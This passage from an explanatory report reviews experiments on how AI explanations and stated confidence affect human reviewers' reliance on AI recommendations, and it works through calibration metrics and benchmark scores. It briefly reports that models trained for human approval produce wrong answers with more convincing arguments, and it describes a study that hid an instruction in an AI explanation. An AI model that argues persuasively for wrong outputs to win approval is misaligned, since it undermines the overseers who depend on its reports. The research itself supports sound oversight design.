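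Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that expertise protects against wrong advice, since a physician can check an explanation against what they already know. That is plausible, but accuracy is a poor test of it here. In the melanoma task, anyone who switched to the AI's wrong answer gave up a right one. A physician who switches from one wrong diagnosis to another is no less accurate than before, and a group that is right 11.5% of the time has few right diagnoses to give up. The physicians could therefore have followed the AI's errors quite often without their accuracy visibly falling.

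The comparison with 320 medical students is better evidence, because they did the same task. Xu and colleagues classed participants as deferential if they correctly diagnosed only images that the AI also got right. The share of deferential participants was about 7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians (confidence interval 0.4 to 13.0). This measure has a similar weakness, since it also counts people who ignored the AI and made their own mistakes on the images it got wrong. Physicians know more, so they would get more of those images right even if they were no more sceptical of the AI.

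The same problem affects the finding that deferential people performed worse without the AI. Among lay participants, the deferential people had an unaided accuracy of 65.8%, against 72.5% for the others. But each lay participant saw only two images that the AI got wrong. Someone who is right 60% of the time would miss both by chance 16% of the time, and someone who is right 75% of the time would do so about 6% of the time. At least part of the link between weak performance and deference therefore results from how deference was defined.

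The physicians' accuracy improved by 17.7 points with written reasons and by 25.8 points with the prediction alone. Zewe reports that they performed best with no explanation, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the confidence interval for the effect of adding written reasons runs from 20.7 points worse to 4.4 points better. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* found that 76 dermatologists did slightly better with explanations than with predictions alone. In Xu's study, written reasons also gave the physicians a better idea of when to doubt themselves. The correlation between their confidence in their diagnoses and their accuracy was 0.494 with written reasons, compared with 0.084 without AI.

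### Whether the AI comes first

Xu and colleagues also varied when people saw the AI's output. In one version, participants judged each image without the AI's prediction, then saw it and could change their answer. In the other, they saw the prediction from the start, gave an answer, and then reconsidered it with the prediction hidden. In both versions, participants made two decisions about each image and had received the same information by the end.

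More people deferred when the AI's answer came first. Among lay participants, the share classed as deferential was 8.4 percentage points higher on average, but the difference was not statistically significant for any type of explanation after the researchers adjusted for other factors. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19.0 points, for those who read written reasons. However, each of the experiment's eight versions had only about 19 of the 153 physicians, so 19 points amounts to three or four people.

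The order had no detectable effect on final accuracy. The estimated difference was 0.5 points for lay people and 2.0 points for physicians. The preprint's abstract nevertheless links showing the AI first to worse outcomes when the AI was wrong. The comparison of final decisions does not show this, at least when it combines the cases the AI got right with those it got wrong. One possible reason is that following an AI more closely does little harm to average accuracy if the AI is usually right. The physicians' interval is also wide, from 9.1 points in one direction to 5.0 in the other, so the experiment could have missed an effect large enough to matter in a clinic.

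### Judgments without an answer key

Many approval decisions, such as which grant applications deserve a closer look, can't be checked the way an exam answer can be marked or a mole diagnosis confirmed by biopsy. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, studied this kind of decision at MIT Solve, which runs yearly competitions for social enterprises. In 2024, 228 people screened 48 entries to its health competition. The researchers counted 72 of the screeners, who were staff, judges or other affiliates, as experts. Most of the other 156 were students.

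Each screener read applications and passed or failed them on five criteria, with a countdown of two and a half minutes per application. MIT Solve regarded three criteria as objective, such as whether the project had at least a prototype, and two as matters of opinion, such as whether the entry was good enough to justify an outside reviewer's time. Every screener worked under two of three conditions: without AI, with pass or fail recommendations from GPT-4, or with those recommendations and a written rationale for each.

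Without AI, screeners' decisions matched GPT-4's recommendations 54% of the time. This rose to 73% when they saw the recommendations and 75% when they also saw the rationales. The small overall difference between the two AI conditions was concentrated in cases where GPT-4 recommended failing an entry on a matter of opinion. Screeners without AI passed these entries 76.3% of the time. The recommendation alone reduced this by 20.3 points, and the recommendation with a rationale reduced it by 31.8 points.

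On objective grounds, the reduction was between 19 and 23 points in both AI conditions, and the rationales made no detectable difference. A likely reason is that a screener can look in the application for a prototype but can't find anything there that settles whether the entry deserves another reader. When screeners had rationales, those who clicked around the application more were more likely to overrule GPT-4 when it failed an entry on objective grounds. But the researchers did not control how much screeners clicked, so some may have clicked more because they already had doubts.

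GPT-4 recommended passing only 42% of the entries, while screeners working alone passed 68%. GPT-4 was stricter partly because Lane and colleagues had chosen a threshold to eliminate more than half the entries, which they call somewhat arbitrary. The screeners who read GPT-4's rationales were therefore adopting a standard that depended partly on a software setting, although what they read looked like a considered opinion.

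The screeners may have been right to agree with GPT-4, since they may have been too lenient when working alone. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), a conference paper covering 3,002 decisions, tested this by comparing the screeners' choices with quality ratings from outside judges. Screening with AI outperformed unaided screening, whether or not the AI gave rationales. Rationales made screeners more likely to follow the AI's recommendations but did not improve the quality of their choices beyond what recommendations alone achieved.

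The working paper differs slightly on this point and reports that screeners given recommendations without rationales chose better entries than both unaided screeners and those given rationales. Rationales did not improve the choices in either version. Lane and colleagues also report signs that rationales led screeners to reject more of the unconventional entries with high potential, which organizers of a competition for new ideas would least want to lose.

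Experts and non-experts responded in much the same way, except when GPT-4 recommended a pass. In those cases, the rationales mainly influenced the non-experts. This seems to contradict the result for physicians, but "expert" here meant someone connected with MIT Solve, not someone with particular knowledge of health care. Knowing how a competition works may not help much in answering a fluent argument that a project is weak. Professional experience did not protect the pilots in the earlier cockpit experiments either.

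### What carries over to approval work

The clearest result across these experiments is that an argument for the AI's output makes people more likely to accept it, but helps them less, or not at all, to find its errors. One-sided arguments, GPT-4V's reasons and GPT-4's rationales all had this effect, on three very different tasks. The evidence on reasoning traces is less certain, because in the only experiment here that tested them, people accepted more of the right answers and about as many of the wrong ones.

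Whether such explanations are harmful depends on how often the system is wrong and how serious each kind of error is. Suppose the reviewer of the 1,000 supplier invoices reacted to written reasons as the lay people in the dermatology study did. Compared with a bare recommendation, the reasons would raise acceptance by 4.8 percentage points among the 950 good invoices and by 6.5 points among the 50 bad ones. The company would pay about 46 more good invoices on time and about three more bad ones. The reviewer's accuracy would improve, but the company would be worse off if a bad payment cost more than about 14 times as much as a wrongly delayed one, as paying a fraudulent invoice easily could.

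That calculation assumes people would react the same way at a different error rate, and the experiments offer little support for this. Palod and colleagues deliberately made half the answers wrong, because with a nearly perfect system even someone who accepts everything does well. The skin classifiers were wrong about once in five or six cases. A reviewer whose assistant is right 95% of the time has less reason to be suspicious and sees fewer errors to learn from, so they may accept a much larger share of the wrong recommendations than these participants did. The participants also judged between 8 and 30 cases each, too few to show what happens after months of routine approvals.

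All the explanations came from models such as GPT-4V, GPT-4 and DeepSeek V3, which were well behind the best systems by late 2026. Newer models make fewer errors, which would directly help reviewers, but their remaining errors may come with better arguments, as happened with the models that Wen and colleagues trained for human approval. The experiments cannot show which change matters more.

The participants also had little opportunity to investigate. Palod and colleagues designed their study to prevent it, the people judging skin images had no patient to examine or question, and MIT Solve's screeners had the application but very little time. An accountant, by contrast, can open the purchase order, and an explanation that identifies the right order and the line to compare may shorten that check. None of these experiments measured explanations used in that way.

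## When an explanation helps a reviewer find an error

An explanation can also make a recommendation quicker to check. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested whether people accept fewer wrong answers when it does. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people choose between accepting the AI's answer, checking it and doing the task themselves, based on the effort each takes and what a right answer is worth to them. Earlier researchers had often attributed overreliance to fixed habits of mind.

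### When checking repays the effort

The paper gives this cost-benefit account in words. A simple version for a reviewer is that a check is worth making when

chance the recommendation is wrong × chance the check shows it × loss from accepting it > cost of the check

Suppose 5% of invoices are bad, the average loss on a bad one is £500, and a check exposes 80% of them. Leaving aside good invoices that the check wrongly holds up, checking one invoice saves £20 on average, so it is worth up to £20 of the reviewer's time. An explanation can make a check worthwhile by making it quicker or the error easier to see. A better assistant makes checking less worthwhile, because if only 1% of invoices were bad, the same check would save £4. The reviewer may also judge the value of a check differently from the company, since the reviewer spends the time but rarely bears the loss.

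Vasconcelos and colleagues varied the effort required and the rewards in five experiments with 731 people. Participants had to say which of a maze's four possible exits could be reached from the start. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Its explanation was a line drawn from the start to that exit, and when the suggestion was wrong, the line passed through a wall.

The first experiment varied the size of the maze. Without an explanation, people accepted more wrong suggestions in medium mazes than in small ones. The drawn line had no detectable effect on overreliance in small or medium mazes, but reduced it in the largest, 50-by-50-square mazes. A small maze is so easy that the line saves little work, but in a large one, following the line is much quicker than searching for the exit.

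In the second experiment, some participants got the same route as a list of directions, such as "left, left, up". They accepted more wrong suggestions than people who saw the line, and about as many as people with no explanation. This is the clearest evidence for the cost-benefit account, because the two explanations contained the same information and differed only in how hard they were to check.

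The third experiment made errors more obvious by turning the line blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong suggestion. But only 15 people saw this version, with about three wrong suggestions each, so the result comes from only about 45 decisions.

The fourth experiment raised the reward for each correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents, and overreliance fell. The AI was wrong slightly more often in this experiment, in 4 of the 16 mazes, so someone who always followed it lost an average of 0.25 cents per maze at the lower rate and 12.5 cents at the higher one. In the last experiment, participants could give up some pay to get an explanation. They gave up more in medium mazes than in small ones, and slightly less than two cents more per maze for a drawn line than for written directions.

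These results show that overreliance is not inevitable, but the explanations were unusually good. Vasconcelos and colleagues gave every wrong suggestion a visible flaw so that poor explanations would not confound the results. A language model's wrong recommendation may have no visible flaw, and Wen and colleagues found that training for human approval can make such flaws rarer. The stakes were also very low, and some participants enjoyed solving mazes.

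### What makes an explanation checkable

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues more broadly that explanations improve decisions only as far as they let people verify the AI's answer. It compares the line through the maze to what computer scientists call a certificate, evidence that makes an answer quick to confirm even if it was slow to find. A person can confirm a way out by following the line, even if finding it required exploring most of the maze.

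On this view, faithfulness hardly matters to a reviewer judging a single recommendation. An unbroken line through a maze proves that the exit can be reached, even if the AI found the exit another way and drew the line afterwards. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations may be useful for other purposes, such as debugging.

The evidence is a table of 29 published results that records whether each explanation allowed verification and whether the person and the AI together did better than either alone. The explanation allowed verification in five cases, and the team did better in all five. The team did better in only three of the other 24 cases, and in those three it also did better when people saw just the AI's answer and its confidence.

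The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, after the results were already public. For example, they counted written arguments about long texts as unverifiable in one experiment and verifiable in another, where the explanations were interactive. That may well be right, but the sorting depended heavily on judgment. They also describe verifiability as a matter of degree, and three examples show the range.

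Suppose an assistant claims, in a proof about whole numbers, that if 4 divides *n*², then 4 divides *n*. A reader can show that this step is wrong by trying *n* = 2, because 4 divides 2² but does not divide 2. The test takes seconds and requires no trust in the assistant. Accepting the proof's conclusion takes longer, because the reader has to check every step.

Suppose an assistant says that a supplier may raise its prices at 30 days' notice, and quotes clause 14.2 of the contract. The reviewer can check the clause in the contract in a minute or two and catch an invented or misread quotation. But they will miss a later amendment that replaced the clause unless they think to look for one.

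A heat map on a photograph of a mole is much harder to use for finding errors. It marks the areas that influenced the classifier, but a bright patch over the mole's edge could accompany a right or a wrong diagnosis. Occasionally it reveals an obvious fault, for instance when the brightest patch is on a ruler beside the mole. That is a reason to distrust the diagnosis, but the doctor still has to examine the mole to find out what it is.

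An explanation's visual format matters less than whether the reader can use it to check the answer. Fok and Weld point out that highlighted text works well when a system answers a factual question by marking a sentence in a trusted source, because the reader can confirm the answer by reading that sentence. When a system instead marks the words that led it to classify a review as positive, the reader learns which words influenced the classification but not whether it is right.

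A failed check can also mislead a reviewer, because an answer may be correct even when its explanation is wrong. If a suggested path through a maze crosses a wall, it doesn't prove that the exit is correct, but another path may lead to the same exit. Likewise, an assistant may cite the wrong purchase order for a valid invoice, so the reviewer should investigate further before rejecting the invoice.

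### Evidence from logic questions and radiology

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the best results for written explanations. Eighty science and technology students answered ten logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and earned money for each correct answer. All of them saw GPT-5's answers, six of which were right. Three of the four groups of 20 also saw additional material.

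| Shown with the AI's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected | Accuracy overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by the language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The model's explanations helped students both accept right answers and correct wrong ones, unlike the one-sided arguments and written reasons in the earlier experiments. The students who read them were the only group to beat the AI's own accuracy of 60%. They scored 24 points higher than the group that saw only the answers, with 16 points coming from accepting more right answers and 8 from correcting more wrong ones. They still left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

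Two features of the task probably helped. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can compare each reason with the text. The researchers also asked GPT-5 for a sentence or two about every answer option, not just the one it chose, which made it easier to see when a rejected option was better.

The result needs repeating with more people. Students in each group made 80 decisions about wrong answers. The group that saw the model's explanations corrected 38, and the group that saw only its answers corrected 22. Cohen and colleagues report the same test statistic for corrected errors as for overall accuracy, probably because of a copying mistake, so the statistical support for the difference in corrected errors is unclear. No group worked without the AI, so the experiment doesn't show how well these students would have done alone.

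Explanations gave no such benefit in the same researchers' experiments with visual puzzles, in which people choose the missing panel of a pattern. Among 100 students, accuracy was 24.6% without AI and between 53.5% and 60.5% with it, and no kind of explanation did significantly better than the AI's answer alone. In a smaller experiment, 27 students saw the AI's answer first and the explanation afterwards. The explanation raised their confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5, while their accuracy went from 49.8% to 48.8%. One possible reason for the difference is that readers had to match a written explanation to shapes, which may be harder than comparing it with other text. Another is that the written explanations for the puzzles came from an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

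In a larger experiment, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 real cases from scans and short descriptions (*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, *npj Digital Medicine*, 2026). One group worked without AI, and the others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats.

| Format of GPT-4's output | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Wrong diagnoses followed |
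|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% | +5.0 points | 25% to 31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short reason | 65% (first on the list) | +2.5 points | 63% to 80% |
| One diagnosis, with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 30% |

Where the table gives a range, the rate depended on whether the explanation was correct. Step-by-step reasoning gave the best results, and Spitzer and colleagues believe it helped the radiologists spot GPT-4's errors. That may be true compared with the list of five, but radiologists who saw hardly any explanation followed wrong diagnoses about as rarely as those who read the full reasoning.

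GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step, so the radiologists shown that reasoning had better advice. A statistical model that adjusted for this still favoured the step-by-step format. But step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage when the researchers kept only the cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong. They note that this comparison leaves out cases where the AI's help made more difference.

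In the step-by-step group, the radiologists accepted 90.8% of correct diagnoses when the explanation was sound and 94.0% when it was not. If they had relied on the reasoning to judge the diagnosis, faulty reasoning should have made them accept fewer. They may have checked the diagnosis against the scans instead.

A flawed explanation can accompany a right answer. In one case, GPT-4 correctly diagnosed a cancer of the eye but listed "pathological confirmation" among its reasons. Surgeons had removed the eye partly to obtain tissue for diagnosis, but the case description didn't include the result. A careful reader could have spotted this error, but would have been wrong to reject the diagnosis because of it.

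### When readers cannot check, or do not

*You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024) seems at first to contradict the maze results. In its experiment, 200 people read short biographies and chose each person's profession from five options, such as teacher, professor or surgeon. Everyone saw an AI's prediction, and about half also saw highlights on the words that had influenced it most. The researchers measured difficulty by how much people disagreed when they classified the same biographies without AI.

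With the highlights, people accepted fewer wrong predictions for easy biographies. The benefit shrank as the biographies became harder, and for the hardest ones, people with highlights accepted slightly more wrong predictions than people without them. In the mazes, explanations had helped only when the task was hard.

The two experiments used different kinds of difficulty. A large maze takes a long time to solve, but anyone can check a line drawn through it. A difficult biography might fit either a teacher or a professor, and highlighting the word "students" doesn't settle which. With an easy biography, the reader already knows the answer and can see that the AI has given weight to the wrong words. Both results therefore fit Fok and Weld's argument, although the second suggests that explanations may not help with decisions that experts find ambiguous.

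The evidence is modest, since it comes from just 14 biographies that the AI got wrong. The link between difficulty and the effect of highlights was statistically significant for agreement with wrong predictions but not for accuracy. Even for the easiest biographies, wrong predictions drew people towards the wrong answer, with or without highlights.

Readers may also skip an explanation that they could have checked. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe et al., 2025) analysed the decisions of 283 people who predicted which university students would drop out. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's suggestion, usually with an explanation, and then decided again. Some participants saw an explanation in which the researchers had hidden an instruction to choose the wrong option, and 87% of them missed the instruction.

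That figure exaggerates the problem. Spillner and colleagues concede that they hid the instruction too well, and it appeared in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first answer. The timings are more informative. Participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation in 44.8% of cases, and about half as long when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. This is a sensible way to save effort, because agreement usually makes an error less likely, but it means people hardly look at explanations when they and the AI have made the same mistake.

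People spent the most time on written explanations, but the extra time did not guarantee better judgment. Written explanations were also among the most persuasive. With them, participants who had no previous experience of AI switched to the AI's answer in 76.7% of disagreements when it was right and 73.3% when it was wrong. Participants with experience were more selective, switching in 51.1% of disagreements when the AI was right and 36.9% when it was wrong.

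Romeo and Conti (2026) reviewed 35 studies in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* and similarly conclude that explanations may make a system more acceptable but often fail to improve accuracy or reduce automation bias. Putting more effort into verification does make people less complacent about wrong recommendations, so Romeo and Conti suggest designing explanations that encourage independent checks. In a conference summary of the work, they list the demands of verification and the complexity of the explanation among the causes of automation bias, along with expertise, trust and knowledge of AI. Vasconcelos and colleagues had varied the first two in their mazes.

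*Verification-focused explanations*, Microsoft's guide for people who build AI products, recommends giving users evidence they can check when the task is a complex visual problem or a factual question. It also warns that measures against overreliance can backfire, and advises developers to test them with the system's actual users.

### How to test an explanation

Before adding an explanation to an approval screen, a company can ask what a reviewer could check in it, how much work the check would take, and whether the check would fail if the recommendation were wrong. The last question is easy to overlook, because confirming a true statement feels useful even if the statement would also be true of a bad invoice.

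Suppose that of the 50 bad invoices in the earlier example, 30 are duplicates, 18 are for goods that never arrived and 2 are fraudulent bills with no purchase order. The assistant could explain each recommendation by saying that the amount matches a numbered purchase order. Checking this takes perhaps 10 seconds per invoice, or just under three hours for all 1,000. The check would catch the two fraudulent bills. The other 48 would pass, because a duplicate matches the same purchase order as the original, and the order exists even if the goods never arrived.

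Alternatively, the assistant could cite the delivery note for the goods and state that no earlier invoice refers to it. If the reviewer needs two minutes to open the note and search past invoices for its number, checking all 1,000 invoices takes about 33 hours but could stop all 50 bad ones. This slower check catches about twice as many bad invoices per hour. If the explanation left out the number and the reviewer had to find the note, the same check might take five minutes per invoice, or about 83 hours for all 1,000. Including the number would save the company about 50 hours, even if nobody found the explanation's wording persuasive.

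The assistant still chooses which facts to mention. A reviewer who checks only those facts may find them all correct and still approve a duplicate payment, so the company should decide which checks matter and require the assistant to provide the information for them. Some decisions can't be checked this way, such as whether an entry to MIT Solve deserved an outside reviewer's time.

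## How far stated confidence departs from accuracy, and why

Suppose the invoice assistant gives one of three confidence values with each of its 1,000 recommendations to pay. As before, 50 of the recommendations are wrong.

| Stated confidence | Invoices | Errors this implies | Actual errors | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 700 | 7 | 21 | 97% |
| 90% | 200 | 20 | 14 | 93% |
| 70% | 100 | 30 | 15 | 85% |
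| All | 1,000 | 57 | 50 | 95% |

The assistant's average stated confidence is 94.3% and 95% of its recommendations are right, so it looks almost perfectly calibrated overall. But the invoices marked 99% contain three times as many errors as that figure implies. The average hides this because the assistant is underconfident about the other 300 invoices. A busy reviewer would most like to skip the 99% group, which contains 21 of the 50 bad invoices.

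### Four ways to score stated confidence

Researchers use several measures of stated confidence, and each misses something. In the formulas below, *p* is the stated confidence as a fraction, and *y* is 1 if the recommendation is right and 0 if it is wrong. The simplest measure is the calibration gap:

calibration gap = average of (*p* − *y*)

A positive gap means overconfidence, and a negative gap means underconfidence. The assistant's gap is 0.943 − 0.95, or −0.007. Errors in opposite directions cancel in this measure, so it does not show the problem at 99%.

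Expected calibration error, or ECE, avoids most of the cancelling. Researchers group the cases by stated confidence, take the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, ignore its sign, and average the differences:

ECE = sum over groups of (share of cases in the group × |average *p* − average *y*|)

For the invoices, the ECE is 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.03 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.035, so stated confidence differs from accuracy by 3.5 percentage points on average. The result depends on how the confidence levels are grouped. A common method divides the scale into ten equal bands, and if 90% and 99% fall into the same band, their errors partly cancel and the ECE drops to 0.023.

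ECE also doesn't measure discrimination, as Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. The earlier assistant that said 95% about every invoice would get a perfect ECE of zero, even though its stated confidence doesn't separate correct answers from wrong ones.

The Brier score averages the squared differences for individual cases, so it needs no groups:

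Brier score = average of (*p* − *y*)²

Lower is better. A wrong recommendation at 99% adds 0.98 to the sum, a wrong one at 70% adds 0.49, and a right one at 99% adds almost nothing. The assistant scores 0.0489, which is slightly worse than the 0.0475 it would get by always saying 95%. That may seem unfair, since the three values do tell the reviewer something. The score can be split to show what happened. If *a* is overall accuracy, then

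Brier score = *a*(1 − *a*) + miscalibration − separation

Miscalibration is the average squared difference between each group's confidence and its accuracy, and separation is the average squared difference between each group's accuracy and *a*. For the invoices, the score is 0.0475 + 0.0027 − 0.0014 = 0.0488. The assistant loses more by stating the wrong percentages than it gains by telling the groups apart. If it stated 97%, 93% and 85% for the same groups, it would score 0.0461 and beat the constant.

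The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. But it mixes confidence with accuracy. A model that is right more often usually gets a better score even if its confidence carries no information, because *a*(1 − *a*) shrinks as accuracy rises above one half.

Discrimination has its own measure, AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is easier to understand as a probability:

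AUROC = P(a random right case has higher confidence than a random wrong case) + ½ P(the two are equal)

AUROC is 0.5 for a useless signal and 1 for a perfect one. The 950 good invoices and 50 bad ones form 47,500 good-bad pairs. The good invoice has the higher confidence in 22,481 pairs and the two are equal in 18,138. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is 0.66. It would still be 0.66 if the assistant stated 9%, 8% and 7% instead of 99%, 90% and 70%, because only the order counts. AUROC therefore can't show a reviewer that only 97% of the invoices rated 99% are good.

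### How current models score

*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models and asked for a probability from 0 to 100 with each answer. The questions covered spatial puzzles, precise arithmetic, single words from well-known books, and facts the models could not have known. The researchers kept the questions private so no model could have trained on them. A human volunteer answered the same questions with internet access and one minute for each.

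The table shows selected results. The last column is *a*(1 − *a*), the Brier score each would have had if it had always stated its overall accuracy as its confidence.

| | Accuracy | Brier score | Score for a constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 |
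| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The two best models tied at 0.103, but Claude Opus 4.6's confidence was more informative. Its score depended more on giving doubtful answers lower confidence, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's depended more on getting answers right. The volunteer's confidence was the most informative by this comparison, but one person is weak evidence about people in general.

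Five of the 15 models had a Brier score worse than 0.1875, the expected score of someone who guesses among four options and says 25% each time. This is a harsh comparison, because a guesser who admits to guessing gets a respectable score even though the answers are useless. Only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did much worse than the constant in the last column. Its confidence was nearly always either close to 25% or above 80%, and it was overconfident about spatial puzzles and half-remembered books. It was also one of Google's newest models in the test, so a recent release date does not guarantee a good score.

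Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question. When asked for something unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day, the better models tended to state 25% confidence but were right considerably more often. As ffrench-Constant and colleagues point out, underconfidence is usually the safer error. It leads reviewers to make unnecessary checks rather than miss mistakes, although enough unnecessary checks leave them less time for useful ones.

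Small models are much more overconfident on hard questions. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, tested models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, small enough for companies to run on their own machines. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult exam with ten options per question, the five main models were right 16% to 29% of the time. Their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points higher, or roughly 85% to 98%.

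Karmakar and Chatterjee also recorded the probability each model assigned to its chosen answer while generating it. On MMLU-Pro, stated confidence was 25 to 60 points above this probability too. On four easier tests, where the models were less overconfident, the two measures were about equally well calibrated, and stated confidence was sometimes better.

Such measurements are easy to get wrong. With one wording of the questions, Mistral-7B stated a readable number in fewer than 1% of its responses on two of the five tests, so an average over the readable ones would have covered almost none of the data. On another test, automated marking that read only the first character of each response cut measured accuracy by 72% to 88% when the models wrote out their reasoning before answering. This error would make a well-calibrated model look severely overconfident.

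### Hard questions and high confidence

Larger models also do poorly on the leaderboard for Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a test of 2,500 expert-level academic questions. The leaderboard uses root-mean-square calibration error, which is similar to ECE but squares each group's difference before averaging and then takes the square root, so large differences count for more. The invoice assistant's error would be 5.2 points by this measure.

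When Humanity's Last Exam came out in early 2025, models typically got fewer than 10% of the questions right, with calibration errors above 80 points. The most accurate model now listed gets 54.8% right with an error of 39 points, and the next gets 46.5% right with an error of 20. The encyclopedia entry *Humanity's Last Exam*, which reproduces Scale's figures from May 2026, lists errors of 38 for GPT-5.4 Pro, 47 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 51 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

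Much of this improvement could have happened even if the models' stated confidence hadn't changed. A model that stated 94% confidence every time would have a calibration error of 89 points if it were right 5% of the time, and 39 points if it were right 55% of the time. The most accurate model's figures are consistent with this behaviour but don't prove it. The second model's average confidence can't differ from its accuracy by more than its calibration error, so it is 66.5% at most, and the model can't be stating 94% every time.

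The test probably makes models look worse than they would in ordinary work. Contributors could submit only questions that several leading models had failed, which selects for questions where a plausible answer is wrong. Some official answers may also be wrong. A 2025 FutureHouse investigation, cited in another version of the *Humanity's Last Exam* entry, suggested that about 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect. When the official answer is wrong, a model that confidently gives the right one is marked as overconfident.

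### Declining to answer

For the newest models, the most widely available figures come from a benchmark that doesn't ask for confidence at all. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual knowledge in fields such as law, health and software, and models may decline to answer. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not get right:

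hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partly answered + declined)

The published scores allow a rough reconstruction of what two leading models did with every 100 questions.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 59 | 5 | 37 | 11% |

The hallucination rate measures how often a model answers when it should have declined. Claude Fable 5.1's rate was 69%, although about a quarter of its full answers were wrong, compared with about 7% for Gemini 4 Carbon. The rate is related to confidence but separate from it. If Fable had marked each of its 22 wrong answers "30% sure", its hallucination rate would be the same, but a reviewer would have had fair warning.

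A model that knows little can also get a low rate by declining nearly every question it can't answer. On the earlier version of the benchmark, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, the lowest rate was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, which has only about a billion parameters. Which behaviour suits a company depends on what happens to declined cases. An assistant like Gemini 4 Carbon would leave reviewers more work to do from scratch but fewer wrong recommendations to catch.

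Scores on this benchmark have risen quickly. When it launched in November 2025, the best net score was 4.8, and all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 20, according to Artificial Analysis. It answered 57% of the questions correctly and about 37% incorrectly, so it rarely declined to answer. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 44 on the same version of the benchmark.

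### Why the number is often wrong

When an assistant writes "97%", it generates the figure in the same way as the rest of its text, not by counting how many similar invoices were valid. The figure can still be informative, because a model can learn from its training which kinds of question tend to produce mistakes. Scale AI found in 2025 that OpenAI's reasoning models stated lower confidence on Humanity's Last Exam than on school-level mathematics problems. But the calibration of one of these models, o3, on the school problems changed with the wording of the prompt, which did not affect how hard the problems were.

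A model may also become more confident in a claim merely because the claim is in its prompt. Wang and Stengel-Eskin call this suggestibility in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025). In their example, a model that knows nothing about the actor Kang Ji-hwan might be 60% confident that he was born in 1980 and, when asked separately, 60% confident that he was born in 1990, though he can't have been born in both years.

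To test the idea, researchers generated ten candidate answers to each of 1,000 trivia questions and measured Qwen3-8B's confidence in each answer separately. A coherent set of probabilities would add up to no more than 1. The totals often exceeded this and tended to be higher for questions the model had answered wrongly. An invoice assistant is in a similar position when it rates the "pay" recommendation it has just written.

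Small models also appear to contain better information about their accuracy than their stated confidence reflects. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, asked Gemma 3 4B 1,000 trivia questions. It was right 57.2% of the time but stated near-maximum confidence in 97.7% of its answers, and its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance (AUROC 0.554). Cacioli then fitted a simple formula, called a linear probe, to the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). The probe separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC between 0.62 and 0.84, depending on where it took its readings.

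Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, studied how information about accuracy relates to information about stated confidence inside models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. For Qwen2.5-7B, one probe predicted how often the model would answer a question correctly over 50 attempts, with a correlation of 0.80. A second probe predicted the confidence the model would state. Each probe corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and the two directions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 (0 means perpendicular and 1 means the same direction).

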